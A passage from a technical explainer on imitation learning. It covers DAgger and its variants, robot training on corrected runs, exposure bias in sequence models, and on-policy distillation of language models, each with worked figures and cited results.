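The μHε bound on extra cost requires a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Training can't minimize that error rate directly, because every change to the policy also changes which situations arise. Ross and colleagues handle this by treating DAgger's rounds as a series of tests.

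In round i, the learner commits to π̂ᵢ. The test consists of the situations that π̂ᵢ then reaches, and ℓᵢ(π) is the error rate that a policy π would have on them. The learner's own score, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ), is therefore its error rate in its own situations. For comparison, take the single policy that does best over all N tests, chosen afterwards with every test in view:

ε_N = min over π in Π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π)

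The learner's average score exceeds ε_N by γ_N, its *average regret*. A training method is *no-regret* if γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, even when each test depends on the policy that came before it.

Retraining on all the data means choosing, in each round, the policy that would have done best on all the tests so far. This is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. After 100 rounds, one more round adds only about 1 percent to the data and barely moves the lowest point, so the policy trained without round 101 does almost as well on that round as one trained with it. The shortfall in round i is on the order of 1/i. Over N rounds these shortfalls add up to about log N, so the average regret falls roughly as (log N)/N.

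Since the N scores average ε_N + γ_N, at least one of the policies must score that or better on its own test. Putting its error rate into the μHε bound gives

extra cost ≤ μH(ε_N + γ_N)

Once N is somewhat larger than μH, the regret term adds at most a constant, and the cost is of order μHε_N. With μ = 5, H = 1,000 and an error rate of 0.001, this comes to 5, whereas the quadratic bound for behavior cloning is 1,000. The two error rates are measured in different situations, so a learner may not achieve the same value for both.

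Several conditions limit the guarantee. A single policy must be able to copy the expert in the situations from every round, including the strange ones that early policies reached, or ε_N will be large. The calculation assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the theorem requires on the order of μ²H² rounds, which is a million for H = 1,000 and μ = 1, although Ross and colleagues used 20 in their experiments. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the proof does not strictly cover the networks that robots now use. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that for some tasks and policy classes, no method that picks its policies from the class itself can bring the average regret to zero. They avoid this problem by letting the learner use mixtures of policies.

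### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. The expert was a person with a joystick. The learner was a linear model that turned the colors of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. With behavior cloning, more laps from the person did not reduce falls, because most of the laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that picks at random among several trained policies while it acts, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

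In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of every button press. The learner had only a description of the screen around Mario and of his recent moves. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished a stage. An average stage was about 4,250 units long. DAgger reached 2,980 when the learner took full control from the second round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's help, early policies got Mario stuck and filled the dataset with images of the same spot.

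Behavior cloning did much worse and stopped improving with more data. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario right up against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies reached the same spots, and the planner's labels taught them how to get out. Still, the best policy covered only about 70 percent of an average stage at a difficulty that most people find fairly easy. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the planner had information that the learner could not see.

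The handwriting test is closer to language. A program read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for each letter to help with the next. Reading each letter on its own, it got 82 percent right. Training it with the true previous letter (teacher forcing) raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. The gain is modest, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the program's next input. DAgger also needed no new labels here, because the correct letter at each position stays the same whatever the program guessed before it, whereas in open-ended writing the best next word depends on the words already there.

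### Costs and variants

DAgger labels each situation with the expert's action and treats every other action as equally wrong. This matters when the learner can't copy the expert everywhere. Suppose it must get one of two equally common situations wrong, and the mistake causes a slight wobble in one and a collision in the other. DAgger's labels give it no reason to prefer the wobble. In a variant called AggreVaTe, the expert takes over after an action and finishes the run, and the total loss shows how much worse that action was than the expert's own choice. In Li and Zhang's formulation, DAgger in effect assigns every wrong action the maximum loss μ, while AggreVaTe uses the estimated loss, which is at most μ. However, AggreVaTe needs a measurable loss for the task and an expert who continues the run for each estimate.

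Another difficulty is that the learner has to act while it is still bad at the task, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous on a road. The guarantee is also weakest where mistakes are dangerous, because μ is large there. DART avoids running the learner. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes DART as adding noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include deviations and the expert's responses to them. In the example of the sloping road, small random nudges during the driver's first minute would have shown that she steers harder when she is farther from the center. But the noise may not produce the kind of mistake the learner will make, such as taking the wrong exit.

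People also tend to label badly when they are not in control. A driver constantly adjusts the wheel to the way the car responds, and naming the right angle from an image is much harder. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points to this lack of feedback as a likely cause of poor labels. Human-gated versions of DAgger, such as HG-DAgger, address both this and the safety problem. A person watches the learner work, takes the controls when necessary and then hands them back, so the labels come from stretches when the person was in control. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes this routine for a robot that folds clothes. An operator steps in when the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, and the share of time spent intervening indicates whether the robot needs more corrections.

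Human gating has its own weakness, which is that people are inconsistent about when they step in. It also takes a lot of their time, as does DAgger in its original form. Twenty rounds of Super Mario produced 100,000 labels, which a person working at the game's speed of five decisions a second would need more than five hours to supply. Some variants therefore leave the decision to software, which calls for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. Liu and colleagues propose that the expert take over only when the learner's action would cost more than a threshold p, and they bound the learner's extra cost by

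pH + δεH²

where δ is the share of steps on which the expert takes over and ε is the learner's error rate on the corrections. With p = 0 the expert is effectively always in charge, δ is 1, and the bound is the quadratic one for behavior cloning. With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001, p = 0.005 and an expert who takes over on 1 percent of steps, it falls from 1,000 to 15. The rule depends on a good estimate of what each action will cost in the long run, which is often hard to get.

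### Robots that train on their own runs

Much recent robot research applies human-gated DAgger to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers fine-tune such a model on demonstrations of a task and then correct it while it works. In *Recova* (2026), this raised average success on a set of real-robot tasks from 23.8 to 77.5 percent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, operators took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and none of seven in the fourth.

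Each round of corrections also adds data, which alone might explain the improvement. *DreamVLA* (2026) tested this on four simulated humanoid tasks, with 100 trials for each. After training on 200 expert trajectories, the policy succeeded in 0, 51, 59 and 0 percent of trials. Three rounds of DAgger raised the total to 800 trajectories and the success rates to 54, 60, 69 and 18 percent. Training on 800 trajectories from the expert alone gave 0, 54, 57 and 0 percent. On the two tasks where the policy had failed completely, quadrupling the expert data made no difference. On the other two, DAgger's advantage over the same amount of expert data was 6 and 12 points, small enough that chance could account for some of it.

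*Pixel-UMI* (2026) compared adding complete corrected runs to the training data with adding only the human interventions, on two tasks: folding a box and hanging a jacket. Over two rounds, average progress through the task rose from 6.8 to 79.8 percent with the complete runs, and to 69.8 percent with only the interventions. Each round let the robot get further into the task, so the next corrections dealt with later stages.

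Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a report on a model built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argue, however, that corrections alone do not provide ideal supervision, "in contrast to theory". Taking over disrupts the run, operators vary in quality, and their corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. An operator may also step in too late. The company's announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that grips the handle of an espresso machine's coffee holder at a bad angle but struggles only later, when it tries to insert the holder.

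The company's method, RECAP, therefore combines corrections with reinforcement learning. A person marks each run as a success or a failure. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If an action improves the predicted outcome by more than a set threshold, the training example gets the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The model trains on both good and bad actions with this label as part of its input, and the label is set to positive when the model works on its own.

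Amin and colleagues compared the result with earlier versions of the model, including one fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on the robot's own runs more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate was above 90 percent on all tasks except the varied laundry. Box assembly used 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with interventions in each of two rounds, so the box assembly result doesn't separate the effect of corrections from that of practice. A T-shirt task used no corrections. Two rounds, each with 300 autonomous runs, raised the number of shirts folded per hour by 50 percent, and the success rate passed 90 percent after the first round.

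The largest result so far comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which used two-armed robots on five tasks, including folding clothes, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The researchers tested every policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Training | Average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36.3% |
| Plus human-gated DAgger | 81.0% |
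| Plus the robots' own successful runs | 97.3% |

The people who operated the same robots by remote control averaged about 81 percent, much the same as the corrected policy. On the three harder tasks, human-gated DAgger with corrections from a single robot could make the policy worse, perhaps because it adapted too closely to one machine and one operator. Adding more robots helped at first, but then performance stopped improving on two of those tasks and declined on the third.

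In the last stage, people only marked runs as successes or failures and reset the scene. The training software took the last few seconds before each failure, looked up similar moments in successful runs, and trained on those successful moments more often. On phone packing with 16 robots, the policy started with a 79.2 percent success rate. Training on successful runs with the lookup raised it to 86.7 percent, while training on successful runs drawn at random lowered it to 64.2 percent. With 96 robots and the lookup, it reached 98.3 percent.

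It is less clear whether a learned value function like RECAP's is worth the trouble. The researchers' own one-round version of RECAP was 11.5 points behind on average. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a simpler method that labels segments directly from the correction data succeeded on 70 percent of attempts to plug in an Ethernet cable, compared with 60 percent for RECAP. But *ViVa* (2026) reports that a better value function raised RECAP's average success on three tasks from 63.3 to 80.0 percent, compared with at most 46.7 percent for imitation alone. Every single-task success rate in that comparison is a multiple of ten, so there were probably few trials.

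## Exposure bias: language models that read their own output

After a few rounds of DAgger, a robot's training data include situations that its own mistakes led to. A language model trained only by teacher forcing has no such data, because a human wrote every *prefix* (the text before the token to be predicted) it trains on. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues named the resulting mismatch between training and generation *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

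Small prediction errors can add up to a large change in the prefix. Suppose that at every step a model gives 2 percent of its probability to tokens that no writer would use there. In training, this adds only about 0.02 to the log loss per token, and the next prefix still comes from the training text. But a 500-token text sampled from the model contains ten such tokens on average, and only about one text in 24,000 contains none. By the end, the model is continuing a kind of text that its training data never included. Because of this drift, the total error again grows quadratically with length in the worst case. Researchers disagree about how close real models come to this worst case.

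### Scheduled sampling and sequence-level training

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed changing teacher forcing by mixing the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. They worked with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary of it forward.

1. For each position in a training text, flip a coin that comes up heads with probability p.
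2. On heads, give the network the true previous token. On tails, give it a token that the network itself predicted for that position.
3. Train the network to predict the next token of the original text.
4. Lower p as training goes on.

The schedule starts with p near 1 because an untrained network's own tokens are close to random. One version sets p = k/(k + exp(i/k)) for training batch i, where k is a constant. With k = 1,000, p is 0.87 after 5,000 batches, 0.5 at about 6,900 and 0.04 at 10,000.

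On image captioning, the method raised a score for agreement with human captions from 89.5 to 92.1, and the group used it in the entry that won a 2015 captioning competition. A network that received only its own tokens from the start of training scored 49.7. Replacing some true tokens with random words, instead of the network's own predictions, gave a score of 90.9, so about half of the gain may come from practice with any kind of corrupted prefix. The method also improved sentence parsing, but with only 40,000 training sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch or only reduced overfitting.

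The main objection concerns the third step. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) writes the training objective as

Σₜ log π(yₜ | ỹ₁, …, ỹₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the input, yₜ is the true token and the ỹ are the mixture of true and predicted tokens. The prefix changes but the target does not, and the two may no longer fit together. Suppose the training data consist of two equally common texts, "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy". With p = 0.5, the network sees the true city half the time. Otherwise it sees its own pick, which is the wrong city half the time. One training example in four therefore asks for "France" after "Rome" or "Italy" after "Paris", and the network that best fits these examples gets the country wrong a quarter of the time. More data do not help, whereas teacher forcing would learn both pairs correctly.

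DAgger avoids this by getting a fresh label from the expert, but scheduled sampling has no expert available. Keeping the old label is harmless in a task like the handwriting test but not in open-ended writing. The captioning gains show that the method can still be worth using when some of its targets are wrong, at least with a gradual schedule.

Ranzato and colleagues replaced the token-by-token target with sequence-level training, in which the network generates a whole output and a formula scores it by its overlap with a reference text. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices in high-scoring outputs more likely. A single score gives little guidance about individual tokens, and a random sentence scores close to zero, so they began with teacher forcing and switched to the score a few tokens at a time, starting from the end of the sentence. Methods of this kind raised scores on translation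 and similar tasks. But Arora and colleagues point out that the researchers who proposed them gave no evidence that the improvement came from reducing exposure bias, which would require measuring it.

### How large the effect is in text

Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich, in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), linked exposure bias to hallucination, meaning fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence. They replaced teacher forcing with a method that scores the model's own translations and found fewer hallucinations on kinds of text not covered by the training data. A plausible explanation is that a model relies more on the words it has already written when the source sentence is unfamiliar.

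Tianxing He and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021). They reasoned that if exposure bias were serious, a model should continue a human-written opening much better than one of its own. They found only a limited difference, which did not seem to grow as the text went on. The models also often returned to reasonable text after a corrupted opening. This is compatible with the less reassuring result, since a model may recover well when the material is familiar and badly when it isn't.

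Arora and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a measure that separates exposure bias from ordinary prediction error. At each prefix, they compare the model's next-token probabilities with an expert's, using

gap(prefix) = Σ_w o(w | prefix) · log [o(w | prefix) / π(w | prefix)]

where o is the expert, π is the model and the sum covers all possible next tokens w. The gap is zero if the two agree. Let R(l) be the gap added up over the first l tokens when the model writes the prefix, and B(l) the same sum when the expert writes it. The *excess accumulated error* is then

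100% × (R(l) − B(l)) / B(l).

If the gaps add up to 2.0 over 100 tokens of the expert's text and to 2.6 over 100 tokens of the model's text, the excess is 30 percent.

Human writers can't supply a probability for every possible token, so a second language model has to act as the expert. Arora and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia text as the expert, and tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on completions of up to 512 tokens. The excess error was 61 percent when the model always chose its most probable token (although the paper gives over 70 percent in a figure caption), 70 percent with a search that tracks several candidate texts at once, and 39 percent when the model sampled from its probabilities. Always choosing the most probable token also produced far more repeated phrases. The excess error therefore depends on how the model picks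 its tokens as well as on how it learned.

The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which makes the total error grow almost quadratically. Arora and colleagues take this to confirm the theory. But the quadratic bound allows an excess of about 51,000 percent at 512 tokens, and the largest excess they measured was 70 percent. The error grows as predicted, but with a very small coefficient, so at these lengths the model would have made most of the error even on the expert's own text.

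Newer measurements also disagree on the shape. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, trained small models that answer questions about images to imitate larger ones, with the larger model as the expert in the formula. Under ordinary training, the excess rose quickly and then leveled off at about 30 percent, which means that total error then grows in proportion to length, at 1.3 times the rate on the expert's text.

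Chen and colleagues then added a training step that samples four candidate tokens from the student at each position and matches the student's next prediction after each one to the teacher's. This kept the excess between −10 and 10 percent. The negative values suggest that a model can agree with its teacher more closely on its own text than on the teacher's, perhaps because its own text is simpler, whereas Arora and colleagues treat zero as the lower limit. The added step raised the average score on six benchmarks from 65.0 to 66.4. This gain is small given that the step removed most of the measured exposure bias, but some of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and short answers leave little room for errors to accumulate.

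Excess accumulated error can also shrink without any training on the model's own text. In *DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026), the student imitates the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. This reduced the excess error compared with standard imitation. For the smallest student, it also raised average overlap with reference answers from 17.6 to 21.1 points. This fits the view that drift depends largely on how well the student predicts.

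All of these figures come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The measure also relies on the expert model to judge strange prefixes, which its training did not prepare it for either, so part of the excess may come from the expert's errors.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more sweeping argument in a 2023 post titled "Why autoregressive language models are exponentially diverging and doomed". An *autoregressive* model generates each token from the ones before it. If each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent for 10,000.

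The formula gives the chance that a text contains no error, which depends only on how often the model errs after a correct prefix. A model that collapses after its first mistake gets the same value as one that carries on normally, so the formula does not really describe exposure bias. It does assume that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them.

The independence assumption matters because errors may come in clusters. At an error rate of 0.001, a 1,000-token text contains one error on average. If errors are independent, 37 percent of such texts contain none. If they occur ten at a time in the tenth of texts where the model lacks some crucial fact, 90 percent contain none. The formula also assumes that e stays the same as texts get longer, but the analysis by Foster and colleagues suggests that the error rate per step can fall when the training examples are longer too.

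Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens differ in importance. They divide them into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, which depend on distant context, and n − k others that grammar and nearby words largely determine. The probability of a correct text is then about

(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the rate on the rest, which they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. What happens in long texts then depends on how fast k grows. The table shows the result for e_key = 0.01 and e_non = 0, values chosen only for illustration.

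| Number of key tokens | 1,000-token text | 10,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% |
| 10 × natural log of the length | 50% | 40% |
| Fixed at 50 | 61% | 61% |

The 9 percent figure comes from a study, cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, that measured the share of tokens in natural text that depend noticeably on distant context. Arbuzov and colleagues describe this share as small and stable, but their conclusion holds only if it shrinks as texts get longer. If the share is stable, the first row applies, and the probability still decays exponentially with a smaller effective e. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

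Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that the gains from majority voting are incompatible with uniformly compounding errors. In one study, sampling several solutions to each grade-school math problem and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 points. This gain is compatible with uniformly compounding errors, because if 37 percent of solutions are right and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the right answer still wins the vote.

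Recovery is a stronger reply. Suppose a text that is on course goes wrong with probability e at each token, and a text that has gone wrong gets back on course with probability r. The chance of being on course after n tokens is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

and it settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, it is about 91 percent at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. With r = 0.0001, it is 39 percent at 1,000 tokens and 9 percent at 10,000. The two-symbol sequence in Kääriäinen's example, where a second mistake undoes the first, has r equal to e and settles at one half.

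Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes return to earlier steps. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models includes a solution in which the model stops partway through and re-examines an earlier step. After initial training on human text, that model learned by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with no worked solutions to imitate. When a model backtracks, the mistake remains on the page but the final answer can still be right, so counting texts with no errors is the wrong measure of success. Backtracking disproves the assumption that errors are permanent, but it does not establish how large r is, and models also sometimes defend their own false statements.

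Recovery probably also depends on the task. In a theoretical model, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows that accumulated error stays below a limit when output tokens depend mainly on nearby tokens, but cannot stay small when they depend on tokens throughout the text. The paper puts code in the first group and creative writing in the second, which seems too simple, since a function name at the top of a file constrains every later call. Error also accumulates less in this model when a checker that is always right repairs the text at intervals. Programming tools come fairly close to such a checker, because a failed test gives a language model information that its own text did not contain.

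METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has the most direct evidence on long tasks. It defines a model's *time horizon* as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours. With e = 0.001, LeCun's formula gives a success rate of one half at 693 tokens, far fewer than a 16-hour programming task requires.

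However, the time horizon measures human time, not tokens, so it does not give a value for e. If a task took 100,000 tokens, an error rate of about seven in a million would also give a success rate of one half, even with no recovery. The result rules out the pessimistic numbers but not the formula. It also concerns models that run programs and read the results, so much of the text they read is not their own.

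### Sound, images and video

Exposure bias is easier to observe in audio models. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from speech by converting noisy audio tokens into clean ones. They measured errors by counting the word differences between a speech recognizer's transcripts of the model's output and of the original clean recording. The table compares three ways of turning sound into tokens. In the column "after retraining", the last five passes over the training data used the model's own earlier tokens instead of the true ones.

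| Audio tokens | True earlier tokens | Own earlier tokens | Own tokens, after retraining | Model that never reads its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

Before retraining, all three models did worse than a model that ignores its previous output. Retraining closed at least 70 percent of each model's gap between reading the true previous tokens and reading its own output, but only the EnCodec model then clearly benefited from reading its own output. The objection to scheduled sampling is weak here, because the correct clean token at each moment is the same whatever the model produced before it. Part of the gap would remain for any model, because the true previous tokens are a strong hint about the next ones.

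Della Libera and colleagues say that text models appear to be less affected. They attribute the size of the effect in EnCodec and DAC to those systems producing several tokens at once for each moment of sound. If each of four tokens is independently wrong 5 percent of the time, about 19 percent of moments contain an error.

Many image generators have a further disadvantage because each token they produce is a list of numbers instead of an entry in a vocabulary. Almost every prediction is slightly off, as with steering angles, and the error stays in the prefix. A text model that puts 95 percent of its probability on the right word writes exactly that word 95 percent of the time, and the prefix then contains no trace of the other 5 percent. Video generators that build each frame from earlier ones have the same problem as image generators, so in *Self Forcing* (2025), Xun Huang and colleagues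 trained one on its own generated frames.

In *RAE-AR*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated images as sequences of 256 such tokens. They measured quality by a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The distance was 3.2 with a standard encoding of 16 numbers per token, and 15.1, 34.1 and 67.6 with three richer encodings of 768 numbers per token. Adding random noise to the true tokens during training, much as DART adds noise to an expert's demonstrations, reduced the last three distances to 9.5, 6.8 and 22.6. This is indirect evidence for exposure bias, because noise can help a network for other reasons and the experiment did not compare true prefixes with generated ones.

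Yu and colleagues also rescaled the tokens to make them easier to predict. This lowered the training loss for all three richer encodings, but on its own it made the images worse for two of them. Rescaling and noise together gave the best images for all three, with distances of 7.5, 6.1 and 9.1.

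## Training language models on their own output with a teacher

Scheduled sampling keeps the original label because no expert is available to supply a new one. When the model being trained is small, a larger language model can supply new labels, even after text that the larger model would never write. *Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, usually on text from a dataset or from the teacher. *On-policy distillation* uses text from the student. It applies DAgger to language models. The student writes text, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

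### One training step

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* and called it generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). When the student writes all the training text, a training step goes as follows.

1. The student writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher reads each response and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
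3. The training software measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position and takes the average.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average, treating the text as fixed.
5. It discards the responses, and the updated student writes new ones.

The loss is

L = average over prompts x and student responses y of (1/T) Σₜ D(q(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

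where q is the teacher, π is the student, T is the length of the response and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions. A DAgger expert names one action for each situation, whereas the teacher rates every possible token. GKD can also mix in batches from a fixed dataset. On GSM-8K, accuracy generally rose with the share of student-written text once that share passed 25 percent. The student first needs ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback is of little use on gibberish.

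Treating the text as fixed has a cost. The student learns better continuations of the texts it reaches, but an early token gets no credit for keeping the student out of trouble later. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, therefore compare the probabilities of whole responses. The update for token t depends on the sum

Rₜ = Σ log [q(yₛ | x, y₁…yₛ₋₁) / π(yₛ | x, y₁…yₛ₋₁)], over s from t to T,

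which includes the teacher's verdict on everything that came after. This makes training noisier, and researchers disagree about whether it helps. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe a method called γOPD that can count later tokens fully, partly or not at all. Partial credit worked best in its experiments, while full credit made the updates much larger and the student's output quickly lost its variety. The AI company behind Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) found no gain from counting later tokens.

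### Forward and reverse KL

The measure D is usually a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which changes when the two distributions swap places. *Forward KL* is the gap that Arora and colleagues used to measure exposure bias. *Reverse KL* exchanges the roles of teacher and student:

forward KL = Σ_w q(w) log [q(w)/π(w)]

reverse KL = Σ_w π(w) log [π(w)/q(w)]

Suppose the text so far is "For dinner we had" and only three words can follow. Neither of the two students in the table can copy the teacher exactly.

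| | pasta | fish | gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so neglecting "fish" adds a large term (0.495 × log(0.495/0.05) = 1.13), while putting 30 percent on "gravel" has little direct effect. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so "gravel" adds 0.30 × log(0.30/0.01) = 1.02. A small student trained with forward KL tends to cover everything the teacher might say and add some nonsense, while one trained with reverse KL tends to concentrate on a few safe answers. If the student could match the teacher exactly, both measures would be zero and the choice would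 not matter, but *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that this rarely happens with language models.

Reverse KL is also practical to estimate. It equals the average of log π(w) − log q(w) over tokens the student samples, so the only teacher output needed is the probability of the one token the student wrote. Many systems use this shortcut, which causes some of the problems described below.

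### First results

Agarwal and colleagues trained T5 models of 77 million to 800 million parameters to imitate one of about 3 billion. They measured each method's gain over the fine-tuned student it started from. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy distillation gained 2.1 times as much as standard distillation on summarizing news articles, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school math. On summarization, the smallest student did better after on-policy distillation with 5 percent of the articles and no human summaries than after standard distillation with the whole dataset. The best divergence depended on the task. Forward KL did well on math, but reverse KL was much better for following general instructions, where the gains on two broad benchmarks were only 1 and 2 points.

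MiniLLM used teachers with up to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the answers of its 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student at 76.4, 73.1 and 64.1 percent of the reference answers' ratings on three sets of instructions. The best standard method scored 73.7, 71.5 and 62.7, and the teacher 79.0, 75.5 and 65.1, so the new method closed roughly half of the gap to the teacher. Some students' answers overlapped more with the reference answers than their teachers' answers did. Gu and colleagues suspect that the teachers, which were trained by teacher forcing, suffered from exposure bias themselves.

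It is less certain that the gains come from training on the student's own text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately, with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Forward KL worked about equally well whatever the source of the text, but reverse KL worked better on the student's. Training on the student's text also helped with harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from the choice of divergence, and some from the noise in teacher-written text that Sriraman and colleagues analyze.

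### Scores and computing cost

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models compared two ways to continue training after ordinary distillation. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces their figures. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
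| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the lead over reinforcement learning amounts to about two problems. The tenfold difference in GPU hours matters more, although it presumably leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab then tried to reproduce the result. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60 percent on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 examples from another reasoning model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation on 77,000 prompts raised the score to 70 percent. Extrapolating from the earlier part of the training curve, supervised fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score. That would take nine times as much computation as distillation, or about 30 times as much if a teacher first had to write the examples.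 Fine-tuning might also have stalled before 70 percent.

The savings come mostly from the amount of feedback. The teacher can grade every token in one pass over the response, while a reward gives the whole response a single grade that doesn't show where it went wrong. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it.

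### A teacher reading text it would never write

DAgger's guarantee depends on the teacher being able to recover from the student's mistakes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured something very close to this in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*. They let the student begin a solution to a math problem, had the teacher finish it, and counted how often the answer was right. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's own. Late in a response, the teacher can hardly repair the student's mistakes, so a low error rate relative to the teacher is little assurance of a correct answer.

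Human experts and teacher models have different weaknesses in unfamiliar situations. A driver who sees a picture of her car a meter off course may name the wrong steering angle, but she knows where the road goes, and her answer points back toward it. A teacher model gives probabilities for the next token in the text, and after an algebra mistake the likely next token is often one that carries the mistake forward. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignored the fact that they melt. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly on its own, penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. A teacher that often goes back to check its work might have put some probability on doing so at that point.

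Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when most of the student's text contains mistakes. They used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train Qwen3-1.7B on 904 math problems that the student solved at most 75 percent of the time. The KL divergence kept falling during training, but accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. The same software raised a weaker student's accuracy on GSM-8K from 43.6 to 48.2 percent, so the software was not at fault.

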